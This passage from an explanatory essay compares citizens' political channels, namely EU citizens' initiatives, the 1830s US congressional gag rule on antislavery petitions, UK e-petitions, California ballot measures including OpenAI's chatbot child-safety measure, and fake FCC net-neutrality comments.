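On 22 July 2026 the Commission used the values ground for the first time, to refuse an initiative called the Save Europe Act. Its organisers, the far-right activists Martin Sellner and Eva Vlaardingerbroek, wanted a temporary halt to new "non-Western" immigration, including student and family visas. They also wanted the "remigration" of illegal migrants, rejected asylum seekers and other groups of non-European migrants whom they considered a serious burden on member states.

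The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1922* (2026) gives the reasons. The organisers had defined the halt by the "ethnic and cultural continuity" of Europe's "native peoples", whom they believed migrants were replacing. The Commission concluded that the halt would discriminate by race and ethnic origin, because it would select people by ethnic, cultural or civilisational origin instead of by any criterion of migration management.

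The organisers objected that "non-Western" referred only to migration from outside the EU and to citizens of non-EU countries. The Commission replied that the organisers were targeting only people of non-European or non-Western origin, so the term could not simply mean foreigners. The organisers also relied on the EU's duty to respect its members' national identities. The Commission cited an April 2026 judgment against Hungary and answered that the treaty protects national identity only where it is consistent with the Union's values.

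This initiative was fairly easy to refuse because it referred to native peoples. EU visa rules already treat citizens of different countries differently, so an initiative that only listed countries and gave economic reasons would be much harder to refuse. The Commission would then have to decide whether it may consider the organisers' motives as well as the text.

The refusal also covered demands that EU law could allow, such as stronger border protection and faster returns of rejected asylum seekers. The Commission reasoned that every aim of the initiative was based on halting non-Western immigration. Before deciding, it sent the organisers a preliminary assessment and invited comments, which they supplied within five days. But they had no right to remove the discriminatory part to save the initiative. They would have had that right if the objection had been that the Commission lacked the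 power to act.

The values ground lets the Commission screen out requests addressed to itself. It has used this power sparingly, even though the Charter covers far more than the small core of international law that binds Swiss initiatives. For example, it registered One of Us, a campaign against the destruction of human embryos, and Mum, Dad & Kids, which would have defined marriage as the union of a man and a woman. Remlinger (2026) reports in *Save Europe Act* that the organisers have challenged the first refusal on this ground. The General Court can now review it, and may have to decide how obvious a conflict with the Union's values must be to justify refusal.

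The campaign had gathered almost 600,000 names on its own website, according to Kosmo's *Massenabschiebungen* (2026), but none of them counts towards the required million signatures. Alemanno thinks the Commission has the stronger legal case but sees a political downside in refusing registration, because the refusal gave the organisers an opponent and supported their claim that Brussels silences dissent. Registration would have given them an official platform and free translations without endorsing their demands.

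A strict values test also prevents less harm here than it would in Switzerland, where voters could put the minaret ban into the constitution themselves. The Commission can still reject a discriminatory initiative after the signatures come in. The best argument for the test is that public authorities should not have to translate, host and publicise a proposal to treat people differently because of their ethnic origin.

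### One of Us and the freedom not to act

The One of Us initiative, which gathered about 1.7 million valid signatures, asked the EU to ban and stop funding activities that involve destroying human embryos, in research, development aid and public health. In May 2014 the Commission replied that it would propose no new law. It considered that existing rules already balanced scientific freedom, ethical standards and human dignity. The organisers went to court to have the reply annulled.

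The Commission first argued that judges could not review its reply, because the reply only stated what the Commission intended to do. The General Court rejected this in 2018. It reasoned that the reply was the Commission's final position after a long and demanding procedure, and that citizens would stop using initiatives if the Commission could dismiss them arbitrarily. But because the Commission has wide political discretion, the court checked only whether it had given adequate reasons and avoided manifest errors, and ruled against the organisers on both points.

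The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld that judgment in December 2019. The treaty allows citizens to "invite" the Commission to make a proposal, and the judges held that the Commission may decline. They compared the citizens' right to the rights of Parliament and the Council to request a proposal. In the Court's view, citizen participation complements representative democracy and cannot take away the Commission's treaty powers.

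Bobek had also pointed out that the EU's legislators let the Commission refuse registration only on manifest grounds. He doubted that they would have been so lenient if a successful initiative could bind the Commission. He may well be right about what they intended, but a lenient test can coexist with a binding result, as it does in Switzerland.

Vogiatzis considers the judgment balanced and doubts that the treaty would have allowed a different one. He welcomes the courts' willingness to review the Commission's replies but expects them to annul few, since the Commission will probably keep giving thorough reasons.

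The later Minority SafePack initiative, which proposed nine measures to protect national and linguistic minorities, supports his expectation. In 2017 the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to register it because the Commission had not given adequate reasons. The organisers then collected more than a million signatures, and Parliament endorsed their proposals. The Commission nevertheless rejected all nine in January 2021, and the Court of Justice upheld its right to do so (Brandt 2026, *From Petition to Policy*). The courts have protected the right to submit an initiative much more firmly than they have limited the Commission's freedom to reject one.

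### What four initiatives obtained

Right2Water called on the EU to recognise water as a human right and to keep water services out of its rules on opening markets. It had an effect before the Commission replied, when the EU institutions removed water services in 2013 from a draft law on concessions (contracts that let companies run public services). The Commission later declined to propose recognising a human right to water. But the 2020 drinking water directive strengthened duties to give people access to water and, according to Brandt, explicitly invoked the initiative.

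Brandt attributes the first of these results to "policy alignment", meaning that the campaign's demand fitted concerns the Commission already had. This makes it harder to say how much the signatures added. Still, the Commission gave up part of its own proposal, since its original draft had covered water services.

End the Cage Age received the most favourable reply. About 1.4 million people supported its demand to end the caging of farm animals, and in June 2021 the Commission promised to propose a phase-out by the end of 2023. It completed an impact assessment and a public consultation but missed the deadline. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry but closed it because the organisers had taken the Commission to court in March 2024. The Good Lobby's *My Voice My Choice wins but other ECI still await* (2026) reports that there was still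 no proposal in 2026. Unlike One of Us, the lawsuit raises the question of whether the Commission can ignore a commitment it made in a reply.

My Voice, My Choice asked for EU money to help member states provide safe abortions to people in Europe who lack access to them. It collected 1,124,513 valid signatures and passed the signature minimum in 19 countries, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission will examine European citizens' initiative calling for EU financial support*. The prime ministers of Denmark, Estonia, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden publicly supported it.

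The European Commission replied on 26 February 2026. It created no new fund but clarified that member states could use the existing European Social Fund Plus for this purpose. The Good Lobby called this a genuine, if modest, step forward. Its practical effect depends on national governments, which would have to take the money from an existing budget and can do nothing if they oppose abortion.

Some publishers remotely disable games people have paid for. The organisers of Stop Destroying Videogames wanted a law requiring publishers to leave such games in working order. The European Commission's *14th valid initiative 'Stop Destroying Videogames' submitted to the Commission for examination* (2026) records 1,294,188 valid signatures, with the minimum reached in 24 member states. The Commission replied on 16 June 2026, nearly six weeks before its deadline. It proposed no law and offered talks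 towards a voluntary industry code, according to Alemanno. Such a code would need the consent of the companies whose conduct had prompted the initiative.

Signature counts explain little of these differences. One of Us collected more signatures than End the Cage Age and got nothing, and the videogames campaign met the minimum in more countries than My Voice, My Choice but did not get a law either. Right2Water had an advantage because legislators were already working on a text they could change.

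### Public reasons and later laws

The drinking water directive and a 2019 food safety regulation both followed citizens' initiatives, although the European Free Alliance, a European party of regional and minority movements, claims in *A heavy blow to direct democracy* that no legislative act has done so in 13 years. The 2019 regulation followed an initiative to ban the weedkiller glyphosate. The Commission rejected the ban but accepted the organisers' demand for more transparency about the studies behind its safety decisions. The Alliance's claim is fairer if it means that the Commission has not given campaigners the main law they requested.

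Supporters of the instrument can point out that the Commission must explain itself even when it refuses. This has some value because organisers learn whether the obstacle is the EU's lack of power, an existing law or a political choice, and can plan their next campaign accordingly. They can also try to hold the Commission to a published promise, as the organisers of End the Cage Age are doing in court.

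But the Commission does not have to reply again if its reasons become obsolete. Save Bees and Farmers called for phasing out synthetic pesticides by 2035. In April 2023 the Commission said that it would not propose a new law and pointed to two proposals already under discussion, one of which would have restricted pesticide use. In February 2024 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, withdrew the pesticide proposal. The Commission had already met its duty to reply, and the Regulation gave the organisers no right to a new answer.

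In at least one case, the European Commission has done better with a promise that required no legislation. The initiative Save Cruelty-Free Cosmetics asked for legislation to end animal testing. The Commission declined in 2023 but promised a plan to phase out animal tests in chemical safety assessments, which it presented on 1 June 2026. The plan cannot itself prohibit a test, but campaigners can now measure the Commission's progress against it.

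Alemanno argues that initiatives that formally failed have often achieved more than those that formally succeeded. Besides Stop TTIP, he cites One Single Tariff, which never collected enough signatures but, he says, added to the pressure that ended mobile roaming charges within the EU. Both examples are plausible, but many other people were campaigning on the same subjects, so the effect of either initiative is hard to isolate.

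He also expects the Commission to find initiatives harder to ignore as they become more frequent. The Commission registered sixteen in a little over a year to summer 2026, against a long-run average of about nine a year. Political movements have begun to use initiatives to build networks of supporters across borders, which should make the next campaign cheaper. More campaigns could make refusal more politically damaging, but the number of registrations is a poor measure of pressure because some initiatives attract only a few hundred signatures.

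An initiative may fail even if the Commission agrees with it. In September 2025, before the organisers of the latest valid initiative had collected their signatures, the Commission proposed suspending the trade concessions in the EU's agreement with Israel. The organisers want the whole agreement suspended, which would require the consent of every member state, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU to review petition to suspend Israel agreement*. A single government could therefore block full suspension even if the Commission and a million citizens supported it.

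## Petitions to a legislature: the American gag rule and the UK e-petition system

A petition is a signed request that an authority is free to ignore. The European Citizens' Initiative also leaves the decision to the authority, in this case the Commission, but obliges it to reply. American abolitionists in the 1830s could not count on a reply. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives had a rule against considering their petitions, and they responded by sending thousands more.

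### The gag rule

The House customarily dealt with awkward petitions by sending them to a committee, printing them and then ignoring them, according to Jenkins and Stewart (2003) in *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics*. In late 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society began a campaign to petition Congress, after southern postmasters had destroyed the literature it mailed to the South. Most of its early petitions asked Congress to abolish slavery in the District of Columbia, where the Constitution clearly gave Congress that power.

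James Henry Hammond of South Carolina wanted the House to refuse even to receive these petitions. The dispute soon took up much of the time set aside for petitions. Members presented petitions state by state, starting in the North, so long arguments over slavery also kept southern members from presenting their own constituents' requests.

Vice President Martin Van Buren needed to keep slavery out of national politics to hold northern and southern Democrats together in one party. With his support, a committee under Henry Pinckney proposed that the House automatically table every paper on slavery, which meant setting it aside without printing it, sending it to a committee or taking any further action. The House passed this first gag rule in May 1836 and renewed it in various forms.

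| Date | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May 1836 | Table all papers on slavery | 117–68 |
| 18 January 1837 | Renew the rule in the same words | 129–69 |
| 21 December 1837 | Extend it to slavery in the territories | 122–74 |
| 12 December 1838 | Renew it, declaring that Congress has no power over slavery | 128–78 |
| 28 January 1840 | Make it a standing rule and refuse to receive the petitions | 114–108 |
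| 3 December 1844 | Repeal it | 108–80 |

The 1840 version was harsher because it barred members from presenting petitions, which they could previously do before the House set them aside. Jenkins and Stewart estimate that the rule lost about 20 votes because of this change. It passed by six.

According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Gag Rule in Congress*, the Senate never passed a gag rule. In March 1836 it decided to receive antislavery petitions but immediately reject their requests without considering them. This did not deny anyone the right to petition, but petitioners got no more from the Senate than from the House.

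### Adams and the right of petition

John Quincy Adams, a former president then representing a Massachusetts district, led the opposition to the gag rule. According to DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site, he thought that everyone, enslaved or free, had the right to petition, and that Congress should receive petitions even if it intended no action. This was a modest demand, since Congress could have met it by returning to its old practice of receiving petitions and ignoring them. It also allowed people who cared little about slavery to take his side.

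Adams kept slavery before the House by asking the Speaker to decide, petition by petition, whether the gag rule applied. In February 1837 he asked about a petition that appeared to come from slaves. Furious southern members tried to censure him and failed, but the House voted that slaves had no right to petition it.

In 1842 John Quincy Adams presented a petition, supposedly from a group of Georgians, to remove him from the chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee. Historians doubt that it was genuine, according to the U.S. House of Representatives, but he used it to defend himself at length and talk about slavery. He also presented a petition to dissolve the Union. The Bill of Rights Institute's *John Quincy Adams and the Gag Rule* recounts that when members again tried to censure him, he had the clerk read the Declaration of Independence aloud and said, "I rest that petition on the Declaration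 of Independence". The House dropped the censure motion by 106 votes to 93.

He also tried repeatedly to have the rule removed when the House adopted its procedures for a new session. In June 1841 he won by 121 votes to 95, but the House reversed the decision within ten days. The Whigs, who had just gained a majority, wanted to get on with their own programme. In February 1844 the House voted against including the gag in a new set of rules, but the next day it shelved the new set by 88 to 87. The old rules, including the gag, therefore stayed in force.

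### What the petitions built

The number of petitions rose steeply after the gag. *When Canvassers Became Activists* (Carpenter and Moore, 2014) counts 159 surviving petitions to the House on slavery from the two Congresses of 1833 to 1837 and 5,437 from the Congress of 1837 to 1839. The first figure is too low, because Pinckney's committee alone reported 176 petitions in 1836 and abolitionists claimed at least 500. Even using the abolitionists' figure, the number grew about tenfold.

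This growth had other causes besides the gag rule. The Anti-Slavery Society grew from just over 400 local chapters in 1835 to 1,350 in 1838, so it had many more people to collect signatures. Almost a third of the petitions in the data concerned Texas, whose possible annexation as slave territory was a new issue. But more than a fifth dealt with the gag rule, which had given the abolitionists a second cause with wider appeal.

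Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette in 2014 that the main audience for petitions to a legislature that had promised not to listen was the press and the public, in towns and villages where opinion on slavery was still unsettled. He develops the idea in *Recruitment by Petition*. A petition consists of a request and a list of names, and the list is useful to the organisers whatever the legislature does with the request. It identified sympathisers when party labels revealed little, since both major parties had members on each side of the slavery question. Respected names near the top reassure people who are nervous about signing. The canvasser, who has talked to everyone on the list, also knows whom to approach for the next campaign.

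Some organisers clearly valued the list of signatures more than its effect on Congress. In Cayuga County, New York, William Duvall kept the original signatures and sent Washington a copy in his own handwriting. An organiser who mainly wanted to persuade Congress would have sent the original, because legislators could not easily tell a copy from fabricated support, and defenders of slavery cited such copies as proof of fraud.

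Carpenter's evidence about where petitions were sent is weaker. Nearly half went to a member from a different district, often Adams, which Carpenter considers an inefficient way for petitioners to persuade their own representative. But Adams was one of the few members who would try to read petitions aloud, so sending them to him made sense for anyone who wanted the House to hear them.

Petitioning also brought people without the vote into politics. Many northern women regarded petitions as their only political voice and saw the gag rule as an attack on it. Angelina Grimké, who toured the North lecturing against slavery with her sister Sarah, urged women to collect signatures as well as sign petitions themselves. Deborah Weston of Massachusetts estimated that she walked 21 miles a week collecting signatures.

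Carpenter and Moore compared petitions from the same place in the same two-year Congress. Petitions that women had taken to other women had about 76 more names than the rest, which averaged 85. Without the few petitions of more than 1,000 names, the difference was 42. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the canvassers from that of the signers, since women may have been more willing than men to sign. Carpenter and Moore think the canvassers made the difference, and cite a study of Rhode Island in which the number of names tripled when women replaced paid male agents.

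Some of these canvassers became leading activists. Mary Ann McClintock helped plan the 1848 convention at Seneca Falls, New York, where the American movement for women's rights began. Charlotte Woodward, who signed its declaration at 18, had canvassed against slavery when she was about ten. Carpenter and Moore also checked a historian's list of reformers active after the Civil War and found that the women on it were about four times as likely as the men to have canvassed against slavery. This result rests on only 15 people, eight of them women. Later research on petitions for women's suffrage supports the general idea. In *Suffrage Petitioning as Formative Practice*, Carpenter, Popp and colleagues found that once women could vote, their turnout was higher in states where more people had petitioned for suffrage.

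### Who ended the gag?

Party politics produced the gag rule, but party seat counts alone do not explain its repeal. The House elected in 1842 and 1843 repealed the rule even though Democrats, who supported it much more than Whigs did, had gained about 50 seats in those elections.

In 1836, 82 percent of northern Democrats voted for the gag, but by December 1844 only 35 percent still supported it, while southern Democrats were unanimous in its favour. Few individuals had changed their minds, but three quarters of the House was new. The new northern Democrats voted 51 to 21 for repeal, while those who had served in the previous Congress voted 8 to 4 to keep the rule. If the newcomers had divided in the same proportion as the veterans, repeal would have failed by 107 votes to 81.

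Jenkins and Stewart connect the newcomers' votes to pressure from their districts, which had an average of 3.1 Anti-Slavery Society chapters, compared with 2.4 in the veterans' districts. The newcomers were also more likely to have faced a candidate from the Liberty Party, which abolitionists had founded in 1840. The party rarely won more than 5 percent of the vote, but in 15 northern races its vote was larger than the margin between the Whig and the Democrat, so politicians in close districts had good reason to worry about it.

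Carpenter links this pressure to the petitions. Counties where people had signed more petitions in 1837–39 gave the Liberty Party's presidential candidate, James Birney, a larger share of the vote in 1844. A model using those petitions and various facts about each county explained 33 percent of the variation in Birney's vote, compared with 24 percent for a model using petitions from 1843–45. Carpenter takes this to suggest that the early campaign built the networks the party later relied on. But people who already hated slavery would have been likely both to sign petitions and to vote for Birney. The earlier petitions may also predict his vote better simply because there are eight times as many, which gives a fuller picture of local opinion.

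The petitions probably contributed to repeal, mainly by helping to create organisations that could unseat northern Democrats. Jenkins and Stewart's published version, *Causal inference and American political development* (2019), also concludes that northern Democrats yielded to electoral pressure. It is harder to say how much of that pressure came from the petitions. The 1840 rule had such a narrow majority that a small change in opinion could end it, and nobody has fully explained why southern Democrats stopped treating support for the gag as a test of party loyalty.

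Repeal restored the right to petition but did not give the petitioners what they had asked for in 1835. Congress did not abolish slavery in the District of Columbia until 1862, during the Civil War.

### E-petitions in the United Kingdom

The UK Parliament now offers petitioners much more than Adams demanded. Any British citizen or UK resident can start a petition on a website that the House of Commons and the government have run together since 2015. Foreign residents can take part, unlike the Muslims in Switzerland who could not sign an initiative against the minaret ban. Staff check a petition once it has five supporters, and published petitions stay open for six months. The government replies to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and the Petitions Committee considers those that reach 100,000 for debate.

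The committee consists of backbench MPs from several parties. It normally schedules a debate for petitions that reach the higher threshold, but it can decline, for example if MPs have recently debated the subject. It can also send back a government reply that doesn't address the petition, question witnesses and publish its own recommendations. These powers make a petition harder to ignore, but the committee cannot make the government change its policy.

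Staff reject more than half of submitted petitions under the admissibility test, most often because another petition already asks for the same thing. They also commonly reject petitions that are unclear or that concern something for which neither the government nor Parliament is responsible. Petitions that are defamatory or offensive, or that could interfere with a court case, also fail. Unlike the gag rule, none of these grounds excludes a subject because a majority finds it inconvenient, and the website lists most rejected petitions with the reason. The rule against duplicates gathers signatures in one place, but it also lets whoever starts first choose the wording for everyone who wants the same action.

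The website is less useful for building a movement. Parliament keeps the signers' names and email addresses, so the person who started the petition never receives the list that Carpenter considers so valuable. Carpenter and Moore also doubt that electronic petitions train activists as the antislavery campaign did, because nobody has to go door to door and argue with neighbours.

Some e-petitions have preceded a change of policy. In 2015 more than 150,000 people signed the chef Jamie Oliver's petition for a tax on sugary drinks. The government first replied that it had no plans for one, but announced a levy in the March 2016 budget. Public health officials and a parliamentary committee had also called for action on sugar, so the petition was at most partly responsible. The effect of petitioning is easier to see in the case of Nicola Thorp, whose employer had sent her home for refusing to wear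 high heels. Her petition led to an inquiry by two committees. Ministers refused to change the law, but in 2018 they published guidance on dress codes.

Even a very large petition cannot force a decision. In 2019 more than six million people asked the government to cancel the UK's departure from the European Union, and the government refused. MPs debated the petition on 1 April in Westminster Hall, a secondary chamber where debates on petitions do not decide whether to grant the request. That same day, in the main chamber, MPs rejected by 292 votes to 191 a motion to cancel departure if that was the only way to avoid leaving without a deal. That vote took place because an MP, Joanna Cherry, had proposed the motion, the Speaker had selected it, and the House had taken control of the day's business from the government, all steps that the petitioners had no power to take.

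## Companies that use citizens' channels: California ballot measures and fake public comments

Unlike the millions of people who signed the UK's 2019 petition, Californians have been able to force a vote since 1911, when reformers introduced the initiative largely to weaken a railway company's power over the state legislature. But companies can sponsor initiatives too, and they can usually afford signatures and advertising more easily than anyone else. If they dominate the process, agenda power goes to those who can pay for it, even though anyone can propose an initiative.

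### California's rules

To put an ordinary law on the 2026 ballot, a sponsor needed the signatures of 546,651 registered voters within 180 days, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative has Entered Circulation* (2026). That number is 5 percent of the votes cast for governor in 2022. Californian sponsors need more than 3,000 signatures a day, compared with about 180 for Swiss committees. Volunteers rarely manage that, so most campaigns hire firms that pay people to collect signatures. California could not ban paid collection as Neuchâtel did, because the US Supreme Court held in *Meyer v. Grant* (1988) that such a ban violates freedom of speech.

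California's legislature can respond by putting its own measure on the ballot, but voters are not asked a tie-break question as they are in Switzerland. If two conflicting measures pass, the one with more Yes votes prevails. The legislature also has less control after the vote than the Swiss parliament, because sponsors in California can write the text of the law, and legislators cannot amend it without voters' approval unless that text allows them to.

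Lassen News reports that sponsors in California can withdraw an initiative until the Secretary of State certifies that it has qualified. They can therefore offer to withdraw an initiative in exchange for concessions, as sponsors do in Switzerland, but a Californian sponsor may be a company bargaining over its own regulation.

### Proposition 22

In 2019 the California legislature passed AB 5, a law that made it harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors. Employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime pay, unemployment insurance and other protections that contractors generally don't get. The ride and delivery app companies Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart wrote Proposition 22 to keep their drivers as contractors.

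The measure combined this exemption with new benefits. It guaranteed drivers 120 percent of the minimum wage, but not for time spent waiting for a job. It also gave them accident insurance and, if they worked enough hours, a contribution to health insurance. Voters could only accept or reject the whole package. A law that combined flexible hours with full employment rights might have been more popular, but it was not on the ballot.

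The companies spent $200 million on the campaign, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026). Their opponents, mainly trade unions, spent about a tenth as much. In November 2020, nearly 59 percent of voters approved the measure.

The companies could also influence what voters expected to happen if the measure failed. In August 2020 a court ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees, and both warned that they would suspend rides in California. An appeals court postponed the order before they suspended service. Unlike the school superintendent, Uber and Lyft could threaten to make the outcome of a failed vote worse. By Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning, this should have made voters willing to accept terms they liked less.

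Proposition 22 allowed the legislature to amend it only by a seven-eighths majority in each house, and only in ways consistent with its purpose. Six of the 40 state senators could therefore block any such amendment. Without this provision, every amendment would have needed voters' approval, so it formally gave legislators more power, but it had little practical value.

Drivers and a union challenged the measure in court, arguing that the state constitution gives the legislature unlimited power over compensation for injured workers, so an initiative could not take it away. A trial judge agreed in 2021 and struck down the whole measure. An appeals court restored most of it in 2023, and the California Supreme Court upheld it in July 2024, ruling that voters can also legislate on the subject. The appeals court had removed a clause that would have treated any law on collective bargaining for drivers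 as an amendment to the measure. This left the legislature free to pass such a law, and in 2025 it gave ride-hailing drivers a right to unionise while remaining contractors.

### OpenAI's rival measure

The companies behind Proposition 22 wanted to undo a law. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, entered California's initiative process to answer someone else's proposal.

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict children's use of companion chatbots, AI systems designed for continuing, human-like conversation. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety, had sponsored the bill. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies had opposed it. Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure that would have banned companion chatbots that posed an "unacceptable risk"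 to children, created new damages in lawsuits over actual harm, and banned smartphones during the school day, according to Ballotpedia's *California Prohibit Certain Uses of Artificial Intelligence by Minors*.

OpenAI filed a rival measure in December. It would have required chatbots to tell minors that they were talking to an AI and to follow a protocol on suicide and self-harm. These requirements largely repeated a law Newsom had just signed. Ballotpedia (2025) reports that each measure had a clause that could void other measures on AI safety. If both passed, the one with more votes would prevail.

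The Swiss parliament had used much the same method against the initiative on cash, but in California the counter-proposal came from a company, OpenAI. Many supporters of the stricter text would probably have voted for both, while voters who wanted little change could have voted only for OpenAI's version to guard against the stricter one, giving OpenAI's version more votes. Critics called the move manipulative and said it was meant to prevent stronger protections.

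The two sides merged their proposals on 9 January 2026 as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The new text banned advertising aimed at children and required companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent safety audits and stop chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children. Common Sense dropped the smartphone ban and a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. OpenAI was to put at least $10 million into the campaign, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*.

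The merged measure also changed who could enforce the rules. Its announced terms match an amended version of OpenAI's December filing, which the Legislative Analyst's Office analysed in *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026). That version left enforcement to the state's Department of Justice, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if the violation was wilful. It did not include the damages for families that were in Common Sense's original measure.

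Other child-safety groups objected that Common Sense had negotiated alone. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that John Bennett, one of the groups' leaders, had expected Common Sense to start with a very strong text and use it to bargain with the legislature. He also pointed out that legislators would need a two-thirds majority to change the measure once voters had passed it. That is much easier to reach than seven eighths, but an ordinary law needs only a simple majority, and the technology was changing quickly.

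### A measure that never reached the ballot

The state cleared the measure for signature collection on 10 February. Two days later the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) and the AI policy group Encode welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead. But OpenAI had only paused the campaign, and in March more than two dozen organisations wrote to ask it to withdraw the measure formally and dissolve its campaign committee. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, objected that companies responsible for harm should not write the rules that govern them.

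In *Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns*, a Decrypt article reposted by MEXC, Adam Billen of Encode said the paused measure still mattered because OpenAI had $10 million in its committee. The company could threaten to pay for the signatures if legislators passed a bill it disliked. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Decrypt's questions. Billen was an opponent describing OpenAI's motives, but the procedure did give the company that option until 25 June, the deadline for the November ballot.

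Neither measure collected enough signatures. On 7 July, Joan Hackeling, a state elections analyst, notified county officials that Common Sense's original measure had failed (Hackeling (2026), *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26185*). On 21 August, she reported that OpenAI's filing had also failed (Hackeling (2026), *CC/ROV Memorandum #26219*).

By then the legislature had taken up the subject again. Common Sense endorsed a new bill in March, and Newsom signed it on 10 September as Senate Bill 1119. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death. The law requires chatbot operators to limit minors' time with chatbots and to alert parents if they detect a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from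 ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies can be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful output, including sexually explicit material and emotional manipulation.

OpenAI supported the law after negotiating over its content. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also joined the negotiations, and that Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. Barring companies from using ballot measures would not have kept them out of these negotiations.

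It is unclear who gained from the threat of a popular vote. OpenAI may have used its measure to soften the bill, as Billen feared. But Common Sense had also threatened to go to the voters, and within a year of the veto it got a law that OpenAI supported. The liability provisions suggest that OpenAI did not get everything it wanted. Lawsuits by bereaved families were also putting pressure on the company, so the ballot measures alone do not explain the outcome.

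According to a *San Francisco Standard* report relayed by Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, several people in the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition had not known that OpenAI was funding it. Voters who have no time to read a proposal can use the name of the organisation on it as a clue, but the name is useful only if they know who funds the organisation.

Alexander Oldham, who had worked in his family's boat-chartering business, used chatbots to help draft two measures that would create state watchdogs over AI companies. He filed both and cleared the first stage, but couldn't pay for signatures. OpenAI asked the state's campaign-finance regulator to investigate his connections, which included a stepsister who worked at Anthropic. Oldham said the connection was a coincidence, and Anthropic said it opposed his measures. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures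 Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026) reports that he withdrew both in February 2026, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". OpenAI had a legitimate interest in finding out whether a competitor was behind the proposals, but an investigation that a company can treat as routine may be enough to make an individual give up.

### Money buys a No more easily than a Yes

*The Populist Paradox* (1999), by the American political scientist Elisabeth Gerber, is the best-known reply to the fear that companies can buy laws at the ballot. Gerber compared economic groups, such as companies and trade associations, with citizen groups whose main resource is their members. She studied campaign contributions in eight states and surveyed the groups about their strategies. Measures financed mainly by citizen groups passed more often than those financed by economic groups. Economic groups did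 much better when they spent to defeat a measure.

Her explanation is that passing a law requires different resources from blocking one. A sponsor must persuade a majority to give up the status quo, and money cannot easily make an unpopular proposal attractive. Opponents only need to raise enough doubt, because unsure voters tend to vote no.

Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian energy company, tested the first half of this argument in June 2010, when it spent about $46 million on Proposition 16. The measure would have required a two-thirds local vote before a city or county could set up or expand a public electricity service. Opponents had roughly $100,000, but nearly 53 percent of voters voted against it, and opposition was strong in the areas the company served. In 2022 online betting companies spent well over $150 million on a measure to legalise their business in California, and more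 than 80 percent of voters rejected it, although its opponents were also very well funded.

The companies behind Proposition 22 had an unusual advantage, so its success may not contradict Gerber. Their drivers were still working as contractors when people voted, so a Yes vote preserved the service customers knew, even though it changed the law. A company that uses an initiative to defend an existing practice can appeal to the caution that normally leads voters to reject initiatives.

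Later research is less reassuring. As in Switzerland, simple comparisons of spending and results can mislead. If sponsors spend most on their weakest measures, their money appears useless even if it raised the Yes vote. To avoid this problem, Thomas Stratmann (2006), in *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?*, compared television advertising across Californian media markets voting on the same measure. He found that advertising in favour was at least as effective as advertising against. John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser (2011) also found, in *Financing Direct Democracy*, that spending on each side affected the result. The Swiss results of Jaquet and colleagues are similar.

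So money can help a proposal pass, but Proposition 16 shows that it does not guarantee a majority. Gerber's finding about blocking is less reassuring for citizens who want to restrain a wealthy industry. In 2012 tobacco companies spent more than $40 million, several times what supporters had, against a proposed tax of one dollar on a packet of cigarettes. The proposal had a large lead in early polls but lost by less than one percentage point. Four years later its supporters proposed a tax of two dollars, which passed with 64 percent of the vote even though the companies spent about $70 million against it.

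### Comments from people who never wrote them

A popular vote limits the influence of money, because real voters must approve a measure. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it usually invites written public comments rather than holding a vote. The agency must consider relevant arguments but does not have to follow the majority, so commenters have about as much formal power as petitioners.

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its rules on net neutrality, which required internet providers to treat lawful traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

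Broadband companies had paid for the largest group through an industry organisation, Broadband for America. Their campaign spent $4.2 million and produced more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal, at about 50 cents each. The organisers hired marketing firms to find supporters by offering rewards such as gift cards. Most of these firms instead attached prepared comments to the names and addresses of people who had never agreed to them. At least one took personal details from a data breach. The investigation found that the organisers had ignored warning signs, but it did not find that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay more than $4 million in penalties.

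A 19-year-old student used invented identities and automated software to submit another 7.7 million fake comments, in favour of keeping the rules. The investigators could not trace the source of a further 1.6 million. Without a check on identity, one person could match an industry's campaign at almost no cost, whereas the Swiss signature forgers had to fill in sheets with the details of real voters.

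The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome, since the Commission's Republican majority had favoured repeal from the start and voted for it in December 2017. But they damaged the public record, because the totals no longer showed what people thought. Ryan Singel of Stanford University set aside form letters and reported in *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018) that 99.7 percent of the roughly 800,000 comments with unique wording opposed repeal. People who write their own comments are not a cross-section of the public, but this result was very different from the impression the mass submissions gave.

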